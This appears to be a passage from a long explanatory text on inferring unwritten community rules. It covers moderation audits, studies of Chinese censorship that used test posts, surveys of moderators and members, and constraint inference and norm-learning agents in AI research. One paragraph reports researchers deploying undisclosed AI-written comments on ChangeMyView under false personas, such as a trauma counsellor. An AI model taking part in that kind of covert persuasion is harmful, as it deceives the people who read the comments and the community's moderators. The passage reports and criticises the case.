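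A small audit can be more informative than a huge log because adding more log data doesn't reveal how many violations moderators missed. Suppose a much larger forum had a million sarcastic comments, of which moderators had removed 20,000. The log would give the long-run removal rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, but the violating share could still be 5% or 40%, depending on how much the moderators missed. Another million comments wouldn't narrow that range. An audit's error comes mainly from random sampling, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Reading 800 comments instead of 200 would roughly halve the width of the interval.

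The comments must be a random sample, though. If the researcher read only those that members had reported or a classifier had flagged, the labels would again be selective. An audit also can't include comments that a filter blocked before publication, unless the moderators share them, or comments that nobody dared to write. To find out how moderators would treat those, somebody would have to post examples or ask the moderators.

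Audits are less efficient when violations are rare. If none of 200 sampled comments break the rule, the true share of violations could still be as high as about 1.5%. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give an item a greater chance of selection if a classifier scores it as risky or if many people saw it, then correct for the unequal chances when they calculate the result. On a forum, a researcher could make flagged comments ten times as likely to enter the sample and count each of them one tenth as much as an unflagged one.

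In three of Pinterest's policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. Relying too much on the scores can also reduce precision. In a simulation, very strong weighting made the interval almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did, probably in part because a violation with a low risk score rarely enters the sample but counts for a great deal when it does.

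### Whose reading of the rule

An audit relies on the auditors' judgement instead of an assumption about what moderators missed, but auditors can also be wrong. Suppose they recognise 90% of violations but also mark 5% of acceptable comments as violations. The formula for wrongful removals still applies, with the auditors' error rates in place of the moderators'. If the auditors mark 15% of surviving comments as violations, the real share is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 12%. Dobi and colleagues use this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, when the language model that labels Pinterest's samples makes large enough errors to matter.

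To estimate those error rates, the researcher needs a set of comments with known right answers, which somebody has to decide when the rule is unwritten. Of the comments reported under Rule 1 on ChangeMyView, members would have removed fewer than half as many as the moderators did, so an audit by members would have measured the members' shared norm instead of the rule the moderators enforced.

The wording of the auditors' question also affects their labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that people label differently when asked for facts than when asked whether something breaks a rule. An auditor asked "Does this comment mock another member?" may say yes to friendly teasing that they would never call a violation. A researcher who counted every yes as a violation would then overestimate how much the moderators had missed.

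The moderators are the best auditors for the enforced rule. The researcher could show them surviving and removed comments in random order, with the surrounding conversation but without the original decisions. Their answers would show what they do when they actually examine a comment. Moderators will disagree about some comments, so several should judge each one where possible.

Appeals can help check the work of outside auditors. Suppose auditors reread a sample of the forum's 600 removals and conclude that at most 20 of the 600 were wrong, but the moderators have already reversed 30 on appeal. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a conflict is evidence of a measurement fault, but not by itself evidence of bad moderation. The auditors may have drawn an unlucky sample, or the moderators may have restored some comments out of goodwill. The auditors may also be reading the rule more strictly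 than the moderators do, in which case they will also overcount missed violations.

A good audit also makes the removal log more useful. The researcher now knows that moderators catch about 12% of violating sarcasm and can use that figure in the first formula instead of guessing. If moderators remove 3% of sarcastic comments the following month, the researcher can estimate that about 25% of that month's sarcastic comments broke the rules. This works only while the catch rate stays the same. If somebody adds a filter for a popular sarcastic catchphrase, removals will rise even though members are no more sarcastic than before, and the researcher will need to read another sample.

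## Testing an inferred rule by experiment and by asking the group

Logs and audits cover only the posts that people chose to write. If moderators remove most sarcastic comments about religion, a researcher may be unable to tell whether they object to the sarcasm, the subject or the people who tend to post both. An experimenter can write the posts, change one feature at a time and randomly assign where each version goes. The fullest example comes from Chinese social media, where the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts first inferred a rule from deleted posts and then tested it.

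### Inferring the censors' rule from deletions

Chinese websites employ their own censors and risk fines or closure if they don't follow the government's guidelines. Many scholars believed that censors mainly aimed to remove criticism of the state. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compared this theory with another, that censors remove posts about events that could bring people together in protest.

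Their programs downloaded posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors had read them, then checked repeatedly whether the posts were still online. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors removed about 13% of posts, mostly within a day. A topic's political sensitivity, as the researchers had rated it, only weakly predicted removal. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive.

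The researchers then looked for bursts, when far more people than usual wrote about a topic. They found 87 and identified the event behind each. Two people separately sorted the events into five kinds and agreed on 86 of them. The researchers then compared the share of posts that censors removed during each burst with the share they removed at other times. On average, the share rose by 27 percentage points during bursts about events with "collective action potential", such as protests or the arrest of someone who had organised them. It fell by 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news.

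Censors removed about 80% of posts on three protest-related events and about 10% of posts on three policy topics, with no measurable difference between posts that criticised the state and posts that supported it. They left up a post that called a city government "shameless with greed", but removed one that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's treatment of people whose homes it had demolished. They also removed a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt.

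The inferred rule was to remove every post about an event that might gather a crowd, whatever the post said about the government. The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which the censors removed at a high rate at all times. A classifier that read only the text of the posts, without knowing the news, would struggle to learn the rule about events.

King and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see posts that websites had blocked before publication. This could have undermined their conclusion about criticism. Suppose people submit 100 posts attacking a leader, a filter blocks 80, and censors later remove two of the other 20. Someone watching the public site would see censors remove 10% of the published attacks, although the filter and censors together had stopped 82% of those submitted.

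### Submitting posts to see what happens

King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, submitted posts themselves so that their study would include blocked posts. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including 97 of China's top blogging sites, and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013.

In each round, they chose events that people were already discussing. Four had collective action potential: a self-immolation over Tibet, a village protest about land taken for a golf course, an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment, and a deadly clash in Xinjiang. Eight others, including a new rental tax and a stock market crash, did not. For each event, assistants wrote some posts that supported the government and some that criticised it.

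The researchers tried to make the posts alike in every other way. Posts about protests and posts about policies contained the same keywords, came from the same assistants and were between 100 and 200 characters long. In each round, an account submitted either a supportive post about a protest-related event and a critical one about another event, or the reverse. The researchers randomly chose the pair, the order and the events, so a strict website was equally likely to receive either pair.

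Writing about a protest-related event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government had an effect close to zero. Of the 12 estimates of this effect, one per event, six were above zero and six below, and only one was clearly different from zero. With 12 estimates, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time.

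An experimenter can also look for the limits of a rule by writing posts that fall just outside it. King and colleagues used 200 of their posts for this, some about a mostly online protest after a school principal took six pupils to a hotel, and others about street protests in Hong Kong. Neither subject clearly raised the chance of censorship, which suggests that the rule covered physical gatherings in mainland China.

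### What observation had missed

Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review before publication. They held 40% of all the researchers' submissions, and 63% of the held posts never appeared. About a quarter of all submissions were therefore lost at a stage the 2013 study could not observe.

Those losses had little to do with protest. Automatic review accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the effect of writing about a protest-related event, and the true figure was probably between −0.7 and 1.6. Human censors produced the effect by deciding which posts to publish or remove. The conclusion of the 2013 study held up, but nobody could have known this from the public posts alone.

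If anything, automatic review held more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. To find out why, the researchers looked for words that were more common in held posts than in others, and found that "corruption" was one of them. People praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word more often than its critics did, so the filter delayed more of the praise. Someone who tried to infer the censors' rule from held posts alone might have wrongly concluded that the censors objected to praise of the government.

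The researchers also built their own discussion site in China, which only they could use. They bought a web address, rented a server and installed a popular forum program. By default, the program held no posts for review, but the site's owner could set it to hold posts that contained certain keywords, started new threads, or came from particular users or internet addresses. Other settings depended on how many points a user had earned or when they had last logged in. This variety of settings may explain why researchers studying different websites had reported conflicting lists of banned words.

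Because they were customers, the researchers could ask the software company's support staff how to satisfy the government. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers also obtained a list of keywords that a software provider had offered its clients in April 2013. It contained all the words they had inferred from held posts except those connected with later events, which shows that such a list can be out of date within months. Researchers can rarely check an inferred rule against written instructions in this way.

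### Disputes about the conclusion

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) reanalysed the 2013 study's aggregate data. They point out that many of the posts coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors might tolerate criticism that the government has requested but still remove other criticism. They conclude that a more conservative version of the original claim is justified.

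The earlier experiment partly answers this objection, because it included a stock market crash, which is not a policy proposal, and criticism had no clear effect on removal there either. The protest-related events are less helpful, because when censors remove about 80% of all posts on a subject, as they did in 2011, criticism can't raise the removal rate much further.

Censors might also treat criticism of the top leaders differently from criticism of officials or policies. King and colleagues checked this without an experiment, using 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed-bun shop in December 2013. Censors removed 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones. The researchers took these rates as about equal, but by a rough calculation from their margins of error, the rate for critical posts could have been up to 12 percentage points higher.

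These results show that censors treated critical and supportive posts about equally, but nearly a fifth of the posts criticising Xi still disappeared. The 2014 paper's summary therefore goes too far when it concludes that people may say "whatever they like" about the state and its leaders.

Leaked records suggest that the censors didn't always do what the government wanted. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, studied leaked documents from Sina Weibo, one of China's largest social networks, and found that the company had disobeyed 16% of the government's directives. Miller attributes this mainly to Sina's fear of censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Some criticism may therefore have stayed up because a company wanted to keep its users, even though the government wanted it removed.

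This matters more for explaining why censors act than for describing what they do. An experiment measures the rule as enforced, which here combined government orders, company interests and the work of individual censors. King and colleagues also drew conclusions about the government's intentions, and those depend on how faithfully companies carry out orders. Their results suggest that who runs a site affects how it censors, since government-run sites held far more posts for review than private ones.

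Internal orders could help separate these influences. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes logs collected by a former Weibo employee, each listing the censorship orders for one day or night shift. According to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, the employee said the logs included most of the department's orders from April 2011 to late 2014. That period covers the experiment and part of the 2013 study. Sina declined to verify the documents. Even if they are genuine, they record what managers told censors to remove, so a researcher would still need the posts to learn what the censors did.

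In 2011 and 2013, posts about possible protests seem to have been much more likely to disappear than posts about other news. On the subjects tested, whether a post was critical seems to have made little difference. Why censors left so much criticism online remains disputed.

### The limits of test posts

The experiment involved 1,200 posts but only four events with collective action potential, because few such events were under way at the time. If censors first classify an event and then remove everything about it, as King and colleagues believe, 400 posts about four events are closer to four observations than to 400. In that case, writing more posts about the same events would add little evidence. Decisions by different websites could count as separate observations, but the websites may have received the same instructions.

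Test posts are also inefficient where moderators miss most violations. On the invented forum, which removes one violation in ten, a researcher would have to post 29 forbidden jokes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one removed.

Experiments can also mislead when a rule depends on who is posting. The researchers used accounts they had created for the purpose, so their results may not apply to a famous dissident or a blogger with a million readers. On Reddit, if a subreddit's AutoModerator removes everything from accounts with little karma, both versions of a test post from new accounts will disappear, and the content will seem to make no difference.

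An experiment also shows only what the rule was at the time. The Chinese experiment is more than 13 years old, so its results may no longer hold. Repeating it would show whether the rule had changed, but would mean misleading more censors and readers.

King and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, and they also made it a rule to disturb the system they were studying as little as possible. They modelled their posts on ones already online and saw no sign that anyone suspected an experiment, but the people who read the posts hadn't agreed to take part.

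A later experiment on ChangeMyView shows how badly this can go. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there to study persuasion rather than moderation. According to Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, which includes an interview with one of the subreddit's moderators, the researchers didn't tell the members, the moderators or Reddit about the experiment until they were preparing to publish. Their accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others.

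Testing a rule against insults by experiment would require posting an insult where its target might read it. The forum's volunteer moderators would have to deal with it. A researcher could get the moderators' permission first, but they might behave differently if they knew test posts were coming.

### Asking the moderators

Showing moderators the test posts privately is often better than publishing them. A researcher could write pairs of posts that differ in one feature, randomly choose which version each moderator sees, and ask what they would do. This keeps the main advantage of an experiment, and it also works for posts that members rarely write.

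It also takes fewer posts, because the moderators examine every one. On the invented forum, if four moderators each judged a different joke and each said they would remove it, that would be stronger evidence than one public removal, provided their mistakes were independent.

Moderators may judge comments differently in a survey than when hurrying through a queue. When ChangeMyView's moderators relabelled old comments for Koshy and colleagues, the two who judged each comment disagreed with each other 14% of the time, about half as often as they disagreed with the original decisions. Moderators may therefore be more consistent in a survey than their past decisions suggest. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and deliberately included comments with unusual histories, such as ones that moderators had removed without a member's report.

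A survey of moderators also can't show what AutoModerator would do. To find out, a researcher could ask for its settings and run the test posts through a private copy, much as King and colleagues did with the Chinese forum software.

### Asking the members

Members are easier to recruit than moderators, but they may not know how their community enforces its rules. To test this, Koshy and colleagues first showed each member five comments and asked what the member would do with each and what the moderators would do. They asked about the rules only afterwards, so that reading the rules wouldn't influence the answers about the comments.

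To test whether they knew the written rules, ChangeMyView members were asked to pick out the subreddit's five rules from a list that also included five from other subreddits. On average, 82% of members picked each real rule and 30% picked each false one. Only 13% classified all ten correctly, but as a group the members clearly had some idea of what the rules were.

Members were much worse at judging how moderators applied the rules. The researchers estimated the correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It ranged from 0.15 for Rule 1, which requires direct replies to challenge the poster's view, to 0.45 for Rule 4, which covers awarding deltas. The correlations were only slightly higher when members tried to predict what the moderators would do.

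Members' predictions of what the moderators would do had a correlation of 0.89 with their own preferences. They seem mostly to have answered with what they would do themselves. A researcher therefore learns little about the enforced rule by asking members to predict it.

The survey had 798 complete responses from 8,376 invitations, and respondents tended to be less active than other members. Adjusting for this barely changed the results. The choice of subreddit may matter more. Koshy and colleagues approached 20 subreddits, and only ChangeMyView agreed to share everything they needed. Its moderators already explain most removals in public, so members of other subreddits may know even less about what their moderators do.

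A more recent survey found a similar gap on a commercial site. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) analysed the answers of 863 registered users who had judged ten real comments from AOL's comment sections. The comments included personal attacks, hate speech and threats to privacy. Users would have left up 66% of the comments, while professional moderators had approved half. The users' decisions matched the moderators' 54% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

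When users chose to leave a comment up, 35% of their explanations were that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal, and 38% were that it wasn't toxic.

Barnoy's survey used only ten comments, so its figures could have been considerably different if the company that ran it had chosen others. Users also saw the comments without the surrounding conversation, which the moderators may have been able to read.

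Some surveys ask whether a moderation decision was fair, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked. Koshy and colleagues describe a study of Slashdot, a technology news site, in which moderators reviewed one another's decisions and called 92% of them fair. In a survey of Reddit users by Jhaver and colleagues, about 60% of people who had just had a post removed called the removal unfair. Neither figure measures whether people had correctly identified the rule, since someone can understand a rule and still think it unfair.

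### When moderators and members disagree

Suppose a researcher infers that ChangeMyView forbids direct replies that merely agree with the poster. Moderators would probably confirm this, but many members, who are more lenient about Rule 1, would not. The members' answers would not be evidence against the rule that moderators enforce.

On NoSleep, readers use downvotes to enforce the norm of treating stories as true. Moderators' decisions might therefore contain little trace of this norm, but a survey of members would find it.

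Whom to ask therefore depends on what the rule is for. Moderators are better judges of whether a newcomer's post will stay up. Someone designing a program to write posts that members will welcome should also ask several members, because the two who judged each comment in the ChangeMyView survey disagreed about 30% of the time.

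## Inferring rules from how people behave under them

People who can't describe a rule may still follow it. A ChangeMyView member who predicts the moderators' decisions badly may still have learned from months of posting which replies cause trouble. Behaviour can also reveal rules that removals can't, because moderators have nothing to remove when everybody obeys a rule. But people avoid things for many reasons besides rules, which makes these inferences difficult.

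### From behaviour to goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a numerical reward. **Inverse reinforcement learning** starts with behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. If a commuter regularly takes a slow coastal road instead of a fast inland one, a researcher using this method might conclude that the commuter values the view.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is always zero, which makes every choice equally good and so is consistent with any behaviour. The maximum-entropy method (Ziebart et al., 2008) narrows the possibilities by assuming that people are more likely to choose actions with higher rewards but don't always choose the best one.

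Some behaviour is easier to explain with a prohibition. A driver who never goes above 100 km/h may be obeying a speed limit. **Constraint inference** takes the reward as given and looks for prohibitions that would explain what people avoid. If someone never did something that would have earned them more reward, something was probably stopping them.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

In Scobee and Sastry's model, the probability of a course of action that breaks no constraint is

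e^*R* / *Z*,

and the probability of one that breaks a constraint is zero. *R* is the total reward for the course of action. *Z* is the sum of e^*R* over everything the constraints allow, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of reward makes an action about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the members of a small humour forum choose between four kinds of comment, and we know how rewarding they find each one.

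| Kind of comment | Reward | Expected share with no ban | Expected share if spelling jokes are banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| Joke about someone's spelling | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| Anecdote | 1 | 15% | 24% |
| Thank-you | 0 | 5% | 9% |

We read ten comments and find only puns and anecdotes. A ban on spelling jokes would lower *Z* from 18.5 to 11.1, making each comment 1.67 times as likely and all ten together about 164 times as likely. A ban on thank-you comments would make the ten together only 1.7 times as likely. We calculate this as we did for the missing political jokes, but the expected share of each kind of comment now comes from what members want.

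A ban on everything we haven't seen would always fit best, so the method needs some way to stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the goal as a trade-off between a good fit and a small set of constraints. In practice, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time:

1. Predict how people would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. Consider every simple constraint that forbids nothing people have actually done, and pick the one that rules out the most predicted behaviour.
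3. Measure how much closer this brings the predictions to the observed behaviour. If the improvement is above a threshold, keep the constraint and start again. Otherwise, stop.

They measure the improvement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. In this model, the improvement is the natural logarithm of the old *Z* divided by the new one. Banning spelling jokes gives an improvement of 0.51. After that, banning thank-you comments would add 0.094, just below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main tests, so the method would infer only the first ban.

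This stopping rule does not directly account for how many comments we have read. If we had seen only a single pun, the method would infer bans on spelling jokes, then anecdotes, then thank-you comments, since each step would improve the fit by more than 0.1. If we had read 10,000 comments without a thank-you, it would still not infer a ban on thank-yous, although the evidence would be overwhelming. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, false constraints were common with fewer than ten examples and a very low threshold. More examples helped because they contradicted some of the false constraints.

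The main simulation used 100 journeys across a nine-by-nine grid with hidden prohibitions. The method found some of the prohibited places, moves and types of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because travellers heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, though it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden.

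### Telling dislike from prohibition

These calculations work only if we know the rewards. Suppose the humour forum's members dislike jokes about spelling, so the reward for one is −3 instead of 2. Such jokes would then make up only about 0.4% of comments even without a ban. Ten comments with no spelling joke would be about 96% as likely without a ban as with a ban, so they would be almost no evidence of a ban.

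If we don't know whether the reward for an action is 2 or −3, we can't tell whether people avoid it because it is forbidden or because they dislike it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so researchers generally assume they know the rewards.

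For the obstacle test, Scobee and Sastry learned the reward by watching people cross the same floor when it was empty. A researcher studying a forum could look at what members posted before a rule existed, or what the same people post elsewhere. Either would be less reliable evidence of the reward than the empty floor was, because people's interests change over time, and a joke that gets laughs on one forum may get none on another, even if both allow it.

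Scobee and Sastry's method also requires that no observed behaviour breaks the rule. If the moderators missed a single spelling joke, the method would give the ban a probability of zero and could never infer it. Liu and colleagues tested more robust methods on simulated robots, using examples in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke a hidden rule. Robots trained on them broke the rule more often as that share rose, and even the most robust method did much worse at 80%.

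About 4.5% of the surviving comments on the invented forum break the enforced rule. That is well below 20%, but the equivalent of a robot's run may be a member's whole history rather than a single comment. If violations were spread evenly among members, about 60% of people with 20 surviving comments would have at least one violation. A few people probably write many of the violations, though, which would leave more histories clean.

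A program may still break a rule after learning only from examples that obey it. Liu and colleagues built a motorway simulation from recordings of real traffic and added a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Depending on the method, programs that had to infer these rules from drivers who obeyed them broke the speed limit in 14% to 33% of test runs and the distance rule in 19% to 41%. The method with the fewest violations produced much worse driving than the others.

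### Avoiding what leads to a violation

Even with perfect examples and known rewards, constraint inference may recover something broader than the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone driving through a forest, where the only rule is not to hit a tree. A driver heading for a tree at high speed may be unable to brake or turn in time, even while the tree is still well ahead. A good driver therefore also avoids the positions and speeds that make a collision unavoidable.

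The **backward reachable tube** contains the forbidden states plus all the states from which reaching them is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, constraint inference recovers the whole tube.

The proof first shows that a driver who must avoid the trees and a driver who must avoid the whole tube have exactly the same best ways to drive. Anyone who enters the tube will hit a tree, so the first driver has to stay out of it as well. The trees are inside the tube, so the second driver never hits one. We therefore can't tell which rule safe drivers have in mind by watching them.

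The learner then compares these drivers with a simulated driver who has no constraints and moves randomly enough to visit every state at least occasionally. It divides how often the unconstrained driver visits each state by how often the safe drivers do, and the logarithm of that ratio is the state's score. The score is infinite for states the safe drivers never visit. If they visit every state outside the tube at least sometimes, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

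Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with a round obstacle and about 200 different journeys. They used one agile version of the car and one that steered and changed speed less readily. The learned constraint resembled the tube for both. For the agile car, the tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, thought they were recovering the rule itself.

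Something similar could happen on a forum where moderators remove insults but allow every topic. Members no longer start threads about tipping in restaurants because those threads soon fill with insults. A learner who knows that members would enjoy discussing tipping sees that they never do, and concludes that the topic is banned. A newcomer who followed this supposed rule would stay out of trouble, but the moderators would have allowed a calm thread about tipping.

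The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it concerns unavoidable failures, and a member who joins a thread about tipping can always choose not to insult anyone. We could count other people's insults as failures too, since Qadri and colleagues allow for outside disturbances such as wind and assume the worst about them. But somebody could post an insult in any thread, so on the worst assumption failure would be unavoidable everywhere in the forum. Members avoid the topic of tipping because it is likely to lead to insults, and the theorem doesn't account for likelihood. It also assumes that the people observed never break the rule and do everything else at least occasionally, which isn't true of a forum's members.

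The example and the theorem do have the same practical consequence. A constraint learned from a sluggish car is too cautious for an agile one, and a "ban" on tipping learned from a quarrelsome forum would be needlessly strict on a polite forum with the same rule against insults.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting examples from systems that handle differently and keeping only the constraints that all of them share. A researcher could compare several forums with the same rules, or look at periods when a forum limited how often each member could post. If threads about tipping appear when posting limits keep arguments from escalating, the topic itself isn't banned. Reading the moderators' stated reasons for removals would be quicker.

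Someone who only wants to avoid trouble may not need to settle the question. Qadri and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lindner and others that collects safe behaviour from people doing different tasks and allows only mixtures of what those people did. The method works even when their rewards are unknown, but a newcomer who followed it would never start the thread about tipping.

### Learning from public punishment

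Punishment gives a learner more direct evidence than avoidance does. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built simulated agents that learn what their group disapproves of. The agents share a simple game world, where they can "zap" one another as punishment. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, every agent's classifier is trained on what that agent saw and whether it fired. Not firing counts as approval. The agents also receive a small reward for zapping when their classifier predicts that the group would disapprove, and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't.

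When someone passes up a chance to punish, it is therefore more like a moderator approving a comment than a comment simply staying up. A classifier trained on all the invented forum's comments would learn that moderators remove about 10% of forbidden ones. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents count behaviour as disapproved only if the predicted chance of punishment is at least 50%, so they would treat everything on the forum as allowed. If they trained only on comments that moderators examined, the predicted chance of removal for forbidden comments would be 80% in the earlier example, and the agents would recognise the rule.

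In one game, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more common it was, so everyone gained if the group settled on one. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups that learned from punishment were better at settling on a colour, but some settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and further punishments reinforced that label. An outsider may therefore learn little from an enforced rule about what the group's members want.

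Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents that could see every punishment. Newcomers to a forum have similarly limited information when moderators explain removals only in private messages.

When a group follows a rule, new evidence of the rule can also disappear. Once the agents stopped doing something, the classifier received no new examples of it and might forget that the group disapproved. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifiers after a fixed period. When they let training continue in a second game, the agents' rewards rose and then fell. The classifiers may have forgotten what the group disapproved of, or they may have learned to label cooperation as disapproved because agents kept zapping cooperative agents at random.

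If a forum retrained a classifier each month on recent removals, the classifier could lose a rule in the same way. Keeping older removals in the training data would help, but some of them might reflect rules that the moderators have since dropped.

### Learning rules by watching others

A learner can also infer rules without relying on punishment, by assuming that everyone shares the same rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that start with a list of 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and others are obligations, such as cleaning the river when it gets dirty. The learner works out what the other agents would do under each rule, given what they want, and raises the probability of the rules that best predict what they actually do.

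In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 300 steps, it had identified 83% of the rules on average. The type of learner that Vinitsky and colleagues used needs millions of steps, but it doesn't need a list of candidate rules or a model of what everyone wants.

The learner also inferred many rules that didn't exist. Its precision fell from 47% at the quarter mark to 32% at the end. By a rough calculation from these averages, it finished with about four true rules and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, the learner still ended up with roughly nine false ones, so its precision was 6%.

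Some of the false rules came from situations that never arose. The agents kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred that moving around at such times was forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A learner could make the same mistake about a forum where nobody posts after midnight because everyone lives in the same time zone. Other false rules merely overlapped with true ones, because the method evaluated each rule separately and couldn't detect redundancy. The precision figure therefore somewhat understates the learner's performance.

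The learner was least sure about a real rule that was hard to follow. Farmers were required to pay the cleaners in apples but often had to chase them to do it. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule a probability of only about 40%, apparently because it mistook failed attempts for the absence of a rule. Similarly, a forum that requires a source for every claim might seem to have no such rule if members often forget to cite one.

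Obligations were also harder to pass on. In another test, where agents died and were replaced, a prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the groups forgot the obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. Many obligations applied only to agents with a particular job, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. A researcher may need more data for rules that apply only to some members, such as ChangeMyView's rules for people who start threads.

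When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established rules, the learners came to agree on some anyway. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others treated this as evidence that the rules did exist. Many of these rules served no purpose. In the same way, newcomers who wrongly think tipping is a banned topic will avoid it, and their silence will help convince the next newcomers. The supposed ban could become a shared norm that moderators have never enforced.

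Rules with no direct benefit can still help a group. If members keep even a trivial rule, newcomers can easily learn that the group takes its rules seriously. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite research in which such rules helped stabilise a system of norms. So a learner shouldn't dismiss a rule, such as a norm against comments that only say thank you, just because it seems pointless.

### Judging the act and the punisher

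A removal may also reveal more about the moderator than about the rule. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers infer both at once. In their model, the observer assumes that an authority considers three things when deciding whether to punish: what it would itself gain or lose, how much the punishment would hurt the target, and whether the punishment would fit the offence. The observer then uses the authority's choice to infer how wrong the act was, and how selfish, biased and concerned with justice the authority is. This is much like applying inverse reinforcement learning to the enforcer.

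In the first experiment, 358 adults in the United States read stories about imaginary societies. In one, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and punishes them harshly, mildly or not at all. When the story didn't explain daxing but said the authority cared about justice, people rated daxing about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale after a punishment than after the authority did nothing. When the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.7 points.

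People who already knew whether the act was harmful learned about the authority instead. They thought an authority who punished a harmless act was biased against the target, and one who did nothing about a harmful act was biased in the target's favour.

A second experiment, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. People tended to learn more about the act when the authority's choice went against the relationship, such as when an ally punished the target or a competitor did nothing. By this logic, a newcomer should learn more from seeing a moderator remove a friend's joke than a rival's.

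Suspicion about a moderator's motives can greatly weaken the evidence from a removal. On the invented forum, one removal of a spelling joke favoured "forbidden" by 95 to 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the moderator has a grudge against the author and removes a tenth of the author's posts. The removal then favours "forbidden" by only about 9 to 1.

People can still disagree about an act after seeing it punished repeatedly. Radkani and colleagues told one group that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless, then showed both groups four harsh punishments in a row. The groups still differed by about two points on how wrong daxing was. They also ended about 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, although both had started uncertain. A group that knew nothing about daxing but trusted the authority came to agree with those who thought it was harmful. Frequent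 removals might similarly teach a rule to members who trust the moderators while convincing others that the moderators are biased.

These experiments measured people's opinions about imaginary societies, and the stories included what participants needed to know about the authority, but readers of a forum often know little about its moderators. Participants also judged whether an act was wrong, which is closer to identifying a shared norm than an enforced rule.

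A punishment's message may matter more than its harshness. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones. If this applies to forums, a removal with a clear explanation might teach people as much as a temporary ban.

### Posters who are still learning

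Constraint inference treats people as experts who know the rules and pursue a known goal. But forum members post to help, show off, win arguments or pass the time, and the same person may have several of these aims in one afternoon. Many also don't know the rules well, so their posts show only what they think is allowed.

Members who know the rules may still avoid more or less than the rules forbid. Suppose a member values posting a comment at 1 point and minds a removal as much as losing 20 points. They will hold back any comment they think has more than a 5% chance of removal. On the invented forum, moderators remove one violation in ten, so this member will hold back spelling jokes if the rules forbid them. They will also hold back an allowed joke if they think it has a 6% chance of removal. Another member, who minds a removal only as much as losing 5 points, will post anything with less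 than a 20% chance of removal, including the forbidden jokes.

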